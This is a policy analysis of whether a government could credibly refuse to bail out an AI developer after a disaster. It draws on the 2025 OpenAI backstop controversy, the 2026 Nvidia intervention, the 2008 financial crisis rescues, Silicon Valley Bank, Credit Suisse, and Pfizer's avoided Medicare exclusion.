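OpenAI's leaders and the White House publicly disagreed about a rescue in November 2025, when no developer was close to failing. On November 5 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make it possible to finance chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." After fierce criticism, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", Gizmodo reported.

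OpenAI had already asked for public support in an October 27 letter to the White House science office. It proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to cover AI servers and data centres, and suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees to help American manufacturers expand, including makers of electrical grid equipment. Friar's retraction therefore did not end the company's requests for help with the industry's costs.

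The economist Tyler Cowen's interview with Altman came out on the same day as Friar's remarks. According to PC Gamer, Altman said that the federal government was "kind of the insurer of the last resort" for anything sufficiently huge, whether or not it had formally agreed to be. He expected AI's effect on the economy to be large enough for this to apply. Altman was not responding to the criticism of Friar, because the interview was recorded on October 17, according to the Conversations with Tyler page for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. His remark describes an implicit guarantee quite precisely, but it was about AI's place in the economy and does not establish that he expected a rescue of OpenAI itself.

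David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on November 6 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. According to The Edge Singapore, he wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models: "If one fails, others will take its place." Altman posted the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added that if the company made mistakes it could not fix, "we should fail." The next day, officials told Bloomberg that a financial backstop for AI companies was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

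Sacks's statement was easy to make because the administration had no failing developer to refuse. He was also addressing companies that ran out of money, and said little about what would happen if a model caused a catastrophe. He had left the post by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so someone else would have to keep the promise.

### Whether other developers could take over

Sacks had also praised the competition between five American companies in August 2025, but he cautioned that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). An important strength of his argument is that if several companies offer models of similar quality, a state can lose one without losing the technology. But exclusion is practical only if customers can switch quickly and the remaining companies have enough computing power to serve them.

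Some customers could switch developers within a day. A person who uses a chatbot to edit emails needs only a new account, and software that already works with several models may need only a change of settings. A company whose AI agents handle payments or medical records has more to do, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions. Engineers have to rewrite and test the instructions, and security staff have to check what the new agents can access.

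The sooner customers can switch to another developer, the less they lose when theirs fails. Suppose a failure costs customers $5 billion on the first day, and the daily loss falls steadily to zero as they switch. If the last customer finishes after 20 days, the total loss is $50 billion. If it takes 160 days, the total is $400 billion, the same as the disruption in the earlier example. A rescue in that example cost the state $250 billion, so the state would prefer to refuse one if customers could finish switching in less than 100 days. The figures are invented, but halving the switching time reduces the total loss as much as halving the number of customers who depend on the developer.

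Spare computing power limits how quickly customers can move. If five developers of equal size each did a fifth of the work and one failed, the other four would need to increase their output by 25%. More generally, if the failed developer had a share *s* of the market, the rest would need to grow by:

s / (1 − s)

If a company with a 27% share, the average for the three largest providers, failed, its rivals would have to take on about 37% more work. For a company with 40%, the increase would be 67%. These estimates are rough because a count of deployments doesn't measure how much computing each one uses. Rivals could free some chips quickly by pausing the training of new models. They could also rent the failed developer's data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies that would need a new tenant. A shortage might therefore last only weeks or months, but during that time someone would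 have to decide which customers, such as hospitals, should get access first.

These measures would not help if the same disaster stopped every developer. The government might suspend rival models until it knew what had gone wrong, even if they did not share the flaw that caused the disaster. Trout warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry and, in the worst case, start an "AI winter", a long collapse in investment and public trust. Customers would then have no other developer to switch to, even though four of Sacks's five companies had done nothing wrong.

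A developer's failure could spread financial losses even if the technology still worked. Leicht agrees with Sacks that the country does not directly need OpenAI to have AI. But he finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, given the deals between the companies and the effect on investors' confidence. This probably overstates the risk to a company such as Google, which has large profits from other businesses. It applies more strongly to developers that need new investment every year to pay for their computing.

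Sacks's reply is therefore most convincing when one developer fails because of poor sales and its rivals are healthy. A liability backstop would apply after an accident, when customers, investors and regulators would be asking whether the other companies' models were safe.

### What would survive a bankruptcy

A developer's bankruptcy would not necessarily shut down its models. American law lets a bankrupt company keep operating while it reorganises its debts, provided it can pay its running costs. Another company could also buy a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model on its own chips. According to Warren's letter to Altman, Microsoft already holds intellectual property rights over OpenAI's models, which might make it easier for it to keep some services going.

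Leicht thinks the economy could absorb many of a failed developer's assets. A data centre can run another company's models, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert to other work. A crash would destroy much of the value investors place on these assets, but the equipment would remain useful. Much of the planned spending is also for data centres not yet built and chips not yet shipped. Refusing to rescue the developer would therefore do less economic damage than the headline spending figures suggest.

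The staff would be harder to keep. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to reporting that Warren cites. Those shares could become nearly worthless in a bankruptcy, and rivals would be eager to hire the employees. The country would keep their skills if they moved to other American companies, but a buyer would struggle to maintain the failed developer's models without them. An old model can run for months without its creators, but someone still has to fix security flaws and respond when it behaves unexpectedly.

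A disaster would also make the sale harder. If a model had caused the damage, its weights might contain the fault, and no hospital could safely use it until engineers had found the cause. Buyers would also want assurance that they were not taking on the victims' claims. A state that wanted to keep the service running without saving the shareholders would need to settle these questions within days, while the company could still pay for electricity and staff.

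### The charge that developers make themselves too big to fail

In a letter to Sacks and another White House official on November 18, 2025, Warren wrote that OpenAI's actions suggested "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy, which would leave the government no choice but to use public money if the company's bets failed (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked whether officials had prepared any explicit or implicit backstop for AI companies. Sacks had not replied by January 28, 2026.

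Altman has denied wanting a bailout, and Warren's November letter cites a *Financial Times* article whose headline quotes his denial that OpenAI is "trying to become too big to fail". In her January letter, Warren objected that when he denied wanting guarantees, he was referring only to OpenAI's own data centres. He had not rejected loans and guarantees for the whole industry, which would help OpenAI more than most companies because its commitments are so large.

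Leicht suggests a motive compatible with Altman's denial. He thinks OpenAI benefits if others believe the government would rescue it, because investors and foreign governments are then more willing to sign large deals, and officials hesitate to withdraw other support, such as help with building permits. He doubts that a rescue itself is the company's main aim, because it might never recover the trust of investors and the public after one. Friar's remark damaged OpenAI's position by making people discuss a bailout openly, after which the White House ruled one out.

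The evidence does not establish what OpenAI intended, since a company that sincerely expected demand to grow quickly would sign many of the same contracts. Whether a state can credibly threaten exclusion depends more on the effects of these contracts than on the reasons for them. Each large deal creates another company that would lose money if the developer failed and would lobby the government to prevent it. A state could reduce this problem by limiting how much a single supplier or lender may depend on one developer, without having to prove bad faith.

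### Government ownership of AI companies

If the state buys shares in a developer, it also stands to lose more by excluding that developer. The Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026, according to a Cato Institute estimate reported by Fortune. Some of these stakes are "golden" shares, which give their owner special rights over company decisions. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that the government often received its stakes in exchange for federal money that had originally come without this condition.

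In June 2026 Trump confirmed that the administration was discussing similar stakes in AI companies. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* traces the talks with OpenAI to 2025, when Altman first proposed the idea. OpenAI might donate some of its shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pass investment gains to American citizens. People in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax paid in shares (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). Sacks attacked Sanders's plan as nationalisation that would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". In mid-July a stake in OpenAI was still only a possibility (Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026)).

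A small stake in the developer would add little to the state's losses from refusing a rescue. In the worked example, refusal cost the developer's owners $500 billion. With a 5% stake, the state would lose $25 billion on its shares, compared with $400 billion from the disruption. The political effect might be larger, since exclusion would reduce the value of a fund that the government had told voters belonged to them. Under Sanders's plan, the state would own a much larger share of each company, and its loss on those shares in the example could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

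If the fund held a stake in only one developer, the government would have a reason to favour that developer over its rivals. If the fund held similar stakes in all the leading developers, it could recover part of its loss on a failed developer as customers moved to the others, but not if they all failed together. A golden share might also help with enforcement by letting officials block a dangerous release or replace the managers responsible, long before they had to consider exclusion.

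### Trump's intervention at Nvidia

In November 2026 the administration intervened at Nvidia, a company it considered essential to the AI industry, although no backstop or public money was involved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 amid reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom American officials suspect of having worked for Chinese intelligence. China has denied this. Days later the board said it was not considering his return. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year by November 20. The board reinstated Huang on November 23.

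Trump said on television that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". Vice President JD Vance and the commerce and treasury secretaries also helped persuade the board. The news site Semafor reported that Trump had joined a board meeting by phone. According to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026), Trump declined to say whether he had, and said only that he "was represented at the board".

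CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials attributed the intervention to concern about the economy. Trump was also worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang. Nvidia's shares rose more than 34% on the morning of Huang's return, and the S&P 500 gained 4.7% that day.

A developer could reasonably conclude that this administration would struggle to tolerate a large fall in share prices. The government acted within days even though Nvidia was still selling chips after losing its chief executive. It also assured the board that Huang posed no national security risk while congressional committees were still investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Officials running a backstop could face the same pressure to declare that a developer had met its safety conditions before investigators had finished.

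The decision-makers may also own shares in the companies affected. Madhani and Rugaber report that Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments by tracking market indexes and that he cannot influence their choices. Even so, a president with such holdings would lose money if an exclusion caused AI shares to fall.

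The case is weaker evidence on whether the government would pay for a rescue. Persuading a board to reappoint an executive cost taxpayers nothing, whereas rescuing a developer after a disaster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even this intervention drew criticism from both parties. Sanders and the former labour secretary Robert Reich warned that it could lead to a bailout at taxpayers' expense, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026). The White House's top economic adviser was still defending the intervention at the end of November (Viviani, 2026, *White House defends Trump's Nvidia intervention as Jensen Huang faces Capitol Hill*).

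Nvidia is also harder to replace than any one of its customers, because it supplies chips to much of the industry. Excluding a single developer might cause a smaller fall in the market, since investors would expect its rivals to gain customers. They would be less likely to expect this if the exclusion followed an accident that raised doubts about every company's models.

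## What governments did in 2008 and afterwards

The 2008 financial crisis is better evidence of whether a government will pay for a rescue. That year American officials had to decide five times in seven months whether to put public money into financial companies that were about to fail. Senior officials had spoken against rescues before these decisions, but they refused only once, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers ran out of cash.

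### From Bear Stearns to Lehman Brothers

In August 2007, losses on American home loans were spreading through the financial system. Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank), said in *Housing, Housing Finance, and Monetary Policy* (2007) that it was not the Fed's job to "protect lenders and investors from the consequences of their financial decisions." He immediately added that the Fed had to consider the effects on everyone else.

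In March 2008 lenders pulled their funding from Bear Stearns, an investment bank with no insured deposits, and it ran out of cash within days. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy it. Shareholders received $10 a share, a small fraction of the price a year earlier, while lenders and trading partners lost nothing. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson later explained in a speech that regulators could take over a failing commercial bank but had no such power over an investment bank.

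In July 2008 Paulson told a House committee that financial firms must be allowed to fail, as Swanson reported in *Paulson Says Firms Should Be Allowed to Fail*. Days later he asked Congress for power to lend to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and buy their shares. Congress had created the two companies, but they had private shareholders. They had issued or guaranteed $5 trillion of debt and mortgage securities. In *Remarks by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Reinforcing Market Stability*, Paulson said there were "no plans" to use the new powers. He said in remarks broadcast by Marketplace (2008) that if people know you have a bazooka, "you may not have to take it out." He expected the existence of the powers to calm investors.

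Less than eight weeks later, the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury promised each of them up to $100 billion. No law had guaranteed their debts, but Paulson (2008) explained in *Statement by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Treasury and Federal Housing* that "ambiguities" in their charters had led investors worldwide to consider the debt almost risk-free. He said the government had a responsibility to prevent the resulting harm because it had created the ambiguities. The implicit guarantee became explicit as soon as investors tested it. Paulson concluded that government support should be "either explicit or non-existent".

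Lehman was next. By September 10, the New York Fed had decided to say publicly that the government would not put money into a rescue. This was partly a bargaining position to make other banks pay, and an internal draft plan left open the possibility of a loan. Timothy Geithner, then the New York Fed's president, later said such a loan would have required a willing buyer. CNNMoney (2008) reports that Paulson told those involved, "There will be no bailout for Lehman." Two last-minute deals fell through, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

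At the White House that day, Paulson said he had "never once considered" it appropriate to risk taxpayers' money on Lehman, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Paulson Tries to Calm Nerves on Wall Street* (2008). He said he did not take moral hazard lightly. But when a reporter asked if the government would now stop rescuing companies, he replied, "Don't read it as 'no more'" (American Banker's *Paulson Never Considered Using Taxpayer Money to Help Lehman*), and the next rescue came a day later.

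### The loan to AIG

Activities outside its ordinary insurance business brought down American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers. A subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG collected regular fees and promised to cover losses on certain mortgage-backed investments. When those investments fell in price or AIG's credit rating dropped, AIG had to give the buyers cash as security. AIG had also lent out its insurers' securities in exchange for cash, and it was losing money on the mortgage bonds it had bought with that cash. State funds protect many customers of failed insurers, but no public guarantee covered the swaps.

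*Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the decisions about AIG. In July 2008 AIG's chief executive asked Geithner for access to the Fed's emergency loans. Geithner refused, saying that access would probably start the cash crisis AIG feared. The company asked at least five more times in roughly the week before September 14. Fed staff worried about moral hazard, and one analysis of AIG's past share returns found that the company was not important to the financial system as a whole.

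AIG may already have been counting on a rescue. One group of investors offered a $30 billion plan that would have given them majority stakes in two subsidiaries and replaced senior management, but AIG's board rejected it. On September 14 a Fed official wrote that AIG was avoiding difficult but viable private options while trying to persuade the Fed to lend. However, the investors' plan depended on $20 billion of Fed credit. Estimates of the cash AIG needed also rose within three days from at most $40 billion to as much as $124 billion, so a private deal might have failed even if the company had tried harder.

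On Monday, September 15, Lehman's bankruptcy shook the markets, and rating agencies downgraded AIG, which then needed another $20 billion. That morning Geithner asked banks to arrange a $75 billion private loan and told them government help was not an option. A former Treasury official told GAO that by late that day Geithner was offering $40 billion of public money. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve (2008) authorised a loan of up to $85 billion, because a disorderly failure could damage already fragile markets and the wider economy.

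The government's terms for AIG were harsh. It took a 79.9% stake and charged interest at 8.5 percentage points above Libor, then a standard rate for loans between banks. AIG also had to pay 8.5% on any part of the loan it did not use. Officials intended the high cost to make AIG repay quickly. The directors objected, but ten of the eleven voted to accept because they saw bankruptcy as the only alternative.

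Having made one loan, the Fed found it harder to refuse the next. AIG borrowed $62.5 billion in little more than two weeks. In October a New York Fed employee argued that bankruptcy would now be the cheapest solution. But bankruptcy would have endangered the money already lent, and officials feared that withdrawing so soon would destroy confidence in government support. In November the Federal Reserve cut AIG's interest rate to 3 points above Libor, and the Treasury bought $40 billion of its shares. By April 2009 the maximum commitment had reached $182.3 billion:

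| Source of support | Maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed loan, reduced from $85 billion | $60 billion | Pay debts as they came due |
| Maiden Lane II, a company the New York Fed set up | $22.5 billion | Buy mortgage bonds from AIG's insurers |
| Maiden Lane III, another such company | $30 billion | Buy investments that AIG had guaranteed |
| Treasury share purchase, November 2008 | $40 billion | Repay part of the New York Fed loan |
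| Further Treasury share purchases, from April 2009 | $29.8 billion | Strengthen AIG's finances |

AIG did not use all of this. It had received $120 billion by September 2009, according to a House Oversight Committee staff report (2012).

Much of the money went to AIG's trading partners, which were mostly large banks. To end the swaps, Maiden Lane III bought the underlying investments at their reduced market price, and the banks kept the cash collateral that AIG had already given them. The purchase price and collateral together came to $62.1 billion, essentially the investments' full face value. An adviser had prepared options for discounts worth between $1.1 billion and $6.4 billion. New York Fed officials told GAO that they asked eight of the sixteen banks for a discount. Only one offered one, on condition that all the others did the same, and the officials gave up within three days.

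The New York Fed had little to bargain with when it asked banks to accept less than AIG owed them. An audit by the bailout programme's watchdog found that the New York Fed thought its earlier loan had removed the threat of AIG's failure (ThinkAdvisor, *Watchdogs Fed Saved AIG After Private Deal Died*, 2009). The banks therefore had no reason to accept a discount. However, GAO found two banks that recalled hints that they might lose access to future help if they refused, although New York Fed officials disputed this.

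The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* (2012) reports that the Treasury and the Fed recovered the full $182.3 billion from the AIG rescue, plus another $22.7 billion. This profit does not show that the rescue was wise, because it leaves out the risk taxpayers took and any carelessness the rescue later encouraged.

### Why harsh terms were not a refusal

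AIG's shareholders lost most of their company in the rescue, though they would probably have lost all of it in bankruptcy. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Fed had no legal authority to take the 79.9% stake. But he awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later set aside the ruling on other grounds. AIG's lenders and trading partners were paid in full, although they could have demanded more caution from the company before the crisis.

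Harsh rescue terms can still give owners some of the incentive to take care that a refusal would. The worked example assumed that a rescue would cost a developer's owners nothing. If it instead cost them 79.9% of their $500 billion, taking care would save them about $4 billion a year, more than the $3 billion it costs. They would then pay for care even if they were certain of a rescue. Any terms that took more than 60% would be enough.

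But owners would have to believe before the disaster that the state would impose such terms and keep them. The Fed reduced AIG's interest rate after only eight weeks, although the government kept its stake. Lenders who expect full repayment would also continue to lend cheaply to a careless company, as they did to AIG before the crisis.

### Two readings of Lehman

Lehman Brothers is the best American evidence that a state can refuse a rescue. It had more than $600 billion in assets, and the government still let it go bankrupt on September 15, 2008. Its shareholders lost everything, and its lenders lost heavily. Companies that had considered a rescue certain now had good reason to doubt it.

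The reasons officials gave for refusing to rescue Lehman make the refusal weaker evidence of resolve. Bernanke told the FCIC, the official inquiry into the crisis, that even with a loan "the firm would fail", and that taxpayers would have lost tens of billions of dollars. Officials later said that Lehman did not have enough good collateral for a loan to be legal. If so, they never had to choose between refusing and a rescue that would have worked. Some researchers argue instead that the Fed could have lent but gave in to political opposition.

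The refusal may also have been a bargaining failure. On the day of the bankruptcy, a commentator on Central Florida Public Media described a game of chicken, with the Treasury and the Fed on one side, in which neither side gave way. If the banks expected the government to pay in the end, they had little reason to pay themselves. On this account, the government carried out its threat because the banks had not believed it.

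On the second reading, Lehman's bankruptcy is the reason the government soon stopped refusing rescues. Fed officials told GAO the bankruptcy was a key factor in their judgment that AIG's failure would endanger the financial system. A former AIG executive went further, saying the Fed would have let AIG fail if its crisis had come before Lehman's. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, argues that lenders had expected rescues because they presumed a large bank's failure would do enormous damage. Lehman's failure did do such damage, because nobody had developed a safe way to close a large bank.

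Within days the Treasury was also guaranteeing money market funds, which many savers used like bank accounts, after one that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full. In October Congress approved $700 billion to deal with the crisis. Paulson had presented this mainly as money to buy troubled mortgage assets and had publicly opposed using it to buy shares in banks. He later said he had told his staff to prepare a plan for buying bank shares before the House acted. On October 14 the Treasury announced it would invest up to $250 billion in banks, half of it in nine of the largest.

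These banks got much better terms than AIG. They paid the Treasury a 5% dividend for the first five years, and their existing shareholders kept control. This leniency fits the theory of companies that fail together, because the government needed the whole industry to keep lending. The government included strong banks as well as weak ones so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as in trouble.

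The two readings of Lehman are compatible, because refusing one rescue can make the next harder to refuse. If a state excluded the first AI developer that caused a disaster, frightened investors and customers might make it much harder to exclude the second. The first developer would then have reason to believe the threat of exclusion, but its rivals might reasonably expect better treatment.

### The American limits on emergency lending

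On September 16, 2008, the day of the AIG loan, Bernanke told his colleagues that the "ideal way to deal with moral hazard" was to settle the rules for intervention before a crisis, according to American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*. Congress tried to do this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

The Fed lent to AIG under a law that let it help almost any company in an emergency if the company provided satisfactory security. Under Dodd-Frank, such loans must come from a programme with broad eligibility, the borrower must be solvent, and the Treasury Secretary must approve the programme. A 2015 Fed rule requires at least five eligible companies and forbids programmes designed to save particular companies from bankruptcy. Dodd-Frank also created a procedure for winding up failing financial companies at the expense of their shareholders and creditors.

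The Fed could therefore not legally repeat its $85 billion loan to AIG. These limits apply only to the Fed, however. Congress could still give the Treasury money to buy shares in a failing company, as it did in 2008, and the Pentagon could pay an AI developer in advance for its services. The requirement for five eligible companies might not stop even the Fed from setting up a loan programme for AI developers, because Sacks counted at least five major American ones. But officials would have to argue that they had not designed the programme to save a single company.

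### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, lost $42 billion in deposits, about a quarter of its total, on March 9, 2023. Regulators closed it the next morning. Federal insurance covered up to $250,000 per depositor, which left more than 90% of the bank's deposits uninsured. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which provides this insurance, initially promised uninsured depositors only part of their money within a week. Any further payment would depend on what the bank's assets sold for.

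On Sunday, March 12, 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said of the 2008 bailouts of bank owners and investors, "we're not going to do that again." That evening the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank would get all their money back. They made the same promise for Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day. An older law allowed them to protect deposits above the insurance limit when a bank's failure threatened the financial system.

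Yellen kept her promise about owners. Shareholders and many bondholders got no protection, and senior managers lost their jobs. Other banks had to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, which the FDIC estimated at $16.3 billion in November 2023. Those depositors were protected even though they had known the insurance limit or could easily have checked it, and some were companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank.

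The Fed also created an emergency loan programme that weekend. It was open to banks generally, as Dodd-Frank required, and accepted bonds as collateral at face value even if their market price had fallen. Silicon Valley Bank had not been subject to the strictest rules for large banks, but when it failed, officials decided that losses to its depositors would endanger the whole system. A government that lists the companies it considers too important to fail may therefore still rescue one that is not on the list.

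Credit Suisse was a harder test because it was on the international list of banks whose failure could threaten the world economy. The Swiss regulator had a plan for winding it up, but on March 19, 2023, the government used emergency powers to arrange its sale to UBS without a shareholder vote. The government guaranteed up to 100 billion Swiss francs of central bank loans and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets.

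Swiss finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said afterwards that following the wind-up plan would have been legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. Switzerland therefore had a usable plan but chose not to use it when the crisis came, which makes this the clearest case of time inconsistency after 2008.

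The sale did impose losses. Shareholders received UBS shares worth only about 3 billion francs, and the regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the cancellation unlawful, and the regulator appealed. Depositors and ordinary lenders lost nothing. The state guarantees ended in August 2023 without costing taxpayers anything.

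### Whether investors still expected rescues

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how far investors' expectations of a bailout changed for large American banks. An early version, presented in 2019, began with the puzzle that investors charged large banks much more to borrow after the crisis, even though the banks had more capital and should have been safer.

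One explanation is that lenders no longer felt so sure of a rescue. To test this, Berndt and colleagues estimated how close each bank was to insolvency and compared the cost of its debt before and after the crisis at the same level of risk. The prices of credit default swaps on the banks help to measure what investors charge for the risk of not being repaid. In simplified form, the yearly premium that a lender needs is:

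chance of insolvency × chance that the state refuses a rescue × share of the loan lost after a refusal

Berndt and colleagues found that, allowing for the risk of insolvency, the largest American banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow from professional investors after the crisis than before it. If the share lenders would lose after the government refused a rescue stayed the same, the simplified formula implies that they thought a refusal 2.7 times as likely as before. Australian National University's *CBE researchers publish in America's top economics journal* reports that the research, which used data from 2001 to 2022, found that the estimated chance of the government not rescuing an insolvent bank had more than doubled.

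Even a large increase could leave the threat too weak. In the worked example, the developer takes care only if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 60%. If lenders had put that chance at 25% before the crisis, multiplying it by 2.7 would raise it to about 68%, which is enough. If they had started at 10%, it would rise only to 27%, and a developer that shared their estimate would still neglect safety.

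A comparison of the years before and after the crisis also cannot easily separate the effect of the new laws from that of the memory of Lehman's failure. If the laws persuaded lenders, a state could try to write similar ones for AI developers, but if Lehman's failure did, the state might have to let a large developer fail before the others believed it would not rescue them.

The Financial Stability Board (2021) reached a broadly similar conclusion from a wider evaluation of the reforms for large banks. It found that the banks were more resilient and easier to wind up, and that measures of moral hazard had improved. It took this as a sign that investors considered the reforms credible. It also said that its members still had gaps to close.

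The economist Martin Hellwig was less convinced. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), a comment on the Board's earlier draft, he argued that the problem of banks too big to fail "is still with us" and that the Board had taken too narrow a view of how shareholders' capital protects the system. American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* reviewed many estimates of the value of the implicit guarantee and found possible weaknesses in all of them. It concluded that Dodd-Frank had probably reduced the expectation of rescues without ending it.

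All this evidence predates the failures of March 2023. Those failures showed that investors in Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds could lose everything, but that governments would still protect ordinary lenders and large depositors. Those events probably strengthened the threat to shareholders more than to anyone else.

### How an AI developer's failure would differ

Banks can fail within days because their depositors and short-term lenders can demand money faster than the banks can sell their assets. Officials then have to decide over a weekend whether to rescue them. Two potential investors in AIG told GAO that a deal like the one they were considering would usually take at least four weeks, and New York Fed officials said that time pressure kept them from properly considering alternatives to their first loan to AIG.

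A developer facing damages claims would probably have more time, since courts can take years to decide who owes what. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, less than three months after its equipment started the deadliest wildfire in the state's history. It expected wildfire liabilities of more than $30 billion. It kept supplying electricity and left bankruptcy in mid-2020.

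A slow failure would make refusing a rescue less damaging by giving customers time to leave. In the earlier example, the state preferred to refuse if customers could switch to other developers in less than 100 days, and months of court proceedings might give them that time before the company closed. But the developer's investors and suppliers would also have those months to lobby for a rescue.

A developer could also fail long before the courts decided its cases. If it needed new investment to pay for computing, it might run out of cash as soon as investors lost confidence, and its suppliers might demand payment in advance. If the model itself was dangerous, engineers might have to switch it off within hours. Customers would then lose the service while the company was still solvent.

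Rescuing a developer might also cost the public more than rescuing AIG did. The Fed lent against assets whose prices had collapsed in a panic and later recovered enough to repay it. A developer's debts to accident victims are a lasting loss, and the same accident would probably make its models and contracts less valuable as collateral. The state might still profit from owning shares if the company recovered, but it would have less reason to expect that. A higher expected cost makes refusal more attractive than it was in 2008.

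Protecting the people who depend on the company would be harder, however. The FDIC could help Silicon Valley Bank's depositors over a weekend because money from its insurance fund was as good to them as money from the bank. A hospital that loses the model it uses to read scans cannot replace it with a payment and needs another working model.

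## Whether states have excluded important firms from other public programmes

In 2008 officials had days to decide whether to refuse a rescue, and no law made refusal a penalty for careless banking. An AI backstop with safety conditions would set the penalty in advance, and officials would usually have time to investigate before imposing it. Several American programmes already work this way. A company that breaks the rules can lose the right to sell medicines through public health insurance programmes or to win federal contracts. Towns and farmers that decline public insurance can lose disaster aid.

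### How Pfizer avoided exclusion from Medicare

Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, buy a large share of the country's medicines. The law automatically bars any company convicted of major health care fraud from both programmes, according to a 2010 CNN report carried by Life Extension Magazine. The drug maker Pfizer faced this penalty over Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug it had promoted for several uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declined to approve because of safety concerns. By the time Bextra left the market in April 2005, more than half of its $1.7 billion in profits had come from prescriptions for uses the FDA had rejected.

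In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, including $1.3 billion in criminal penalties, in what the Justice Department called its largest health care fraud settlement. Pfizer also accepted closer supervision, and its senior executives and directors had to certify compliance each year. But the company that pleaded guilty was a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc. Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* traces its ownership to Pfizer through three other companies. Pfizer had created the subsidiary in 2007, on the day it reached a plea deal in an earlier kickback case. Medicare excluded the subsidiary, which had never sold a pill, and continued to buy from Pfizer.

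Prosecutors told CNN that excluding Pfizer would probably have destroyed it. *The Short Arm of the Law*, posted by mindbrane on the news site Slashdot, quotes their three reasons for avoiding this: patients would lose their medicines, employees who had no part in the fraud would lose their jobs, and shareholders would lose money. Of these groups, only the patients and employees had no say in how the company behaved. Techdirt objected that other companies would probably have taken over Pfizer's products if it had closed. That is plausible in the long run, because a bankrupt company can sell its patents. But until a sale went through, nobody else could legally make a patented drug, and patients could not wait months for one.

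Officials had almost no legal way to waive the exclusion after a conviction, so they avoided it by choosing which company to charge. An AI backstop that automatically excluded any developer in breach of its conditions could fail in the same way, because whoever made the official finding of a breach could attribute it to a minor subsidiary.

The fine was large but probably a weak deterrent. If slightly more than half of Bextra's profits came from the rejected uses, Pfizer gained at least $850 million from them. A criminal penalty of $1.3 billion outweighs that gain only if the company thinks its chance of being caught is above about 65%. The $1 billion civil payment lowers that threshold somewhat, although it also covered three other drugs. Pfizer's record suggests it was not very afraid of being penalised. According to the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, Pfizer was breaking the same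 laws elsewhere in its business while it was in his office settling a case against another subsidiary, Warner-Lambert. A lawyer for some of the whistleblowers said drug companies were "too big to wipe off the map" (Reuters Events' *Marketing unapproved drugs has landed Pfizer in big trouble*).

### Waivers for Boeing and BP

Officials have much more freedom over federal contracts. They can suspend a contractor during an investigation or debar it for a fixed period, and either measure stops it from winning new contracts across the executive branch. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2025), they don't have to do either when a contractor commits misconduct, but should consider how serious it was, whether the contractor cooperated and what it has done to prevent a repetition. An agency can also keep dealing with an excluded contractor if the agency's head gives "compelling reasons" in writing.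 The Defense Department's examples, in CustomsMobile's *Effect of listing*, include urgency and cases where only the excluded contractor can supply what the department needs. But agency heads generally cannot waive exclusions that Congress writes into a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* (2010).

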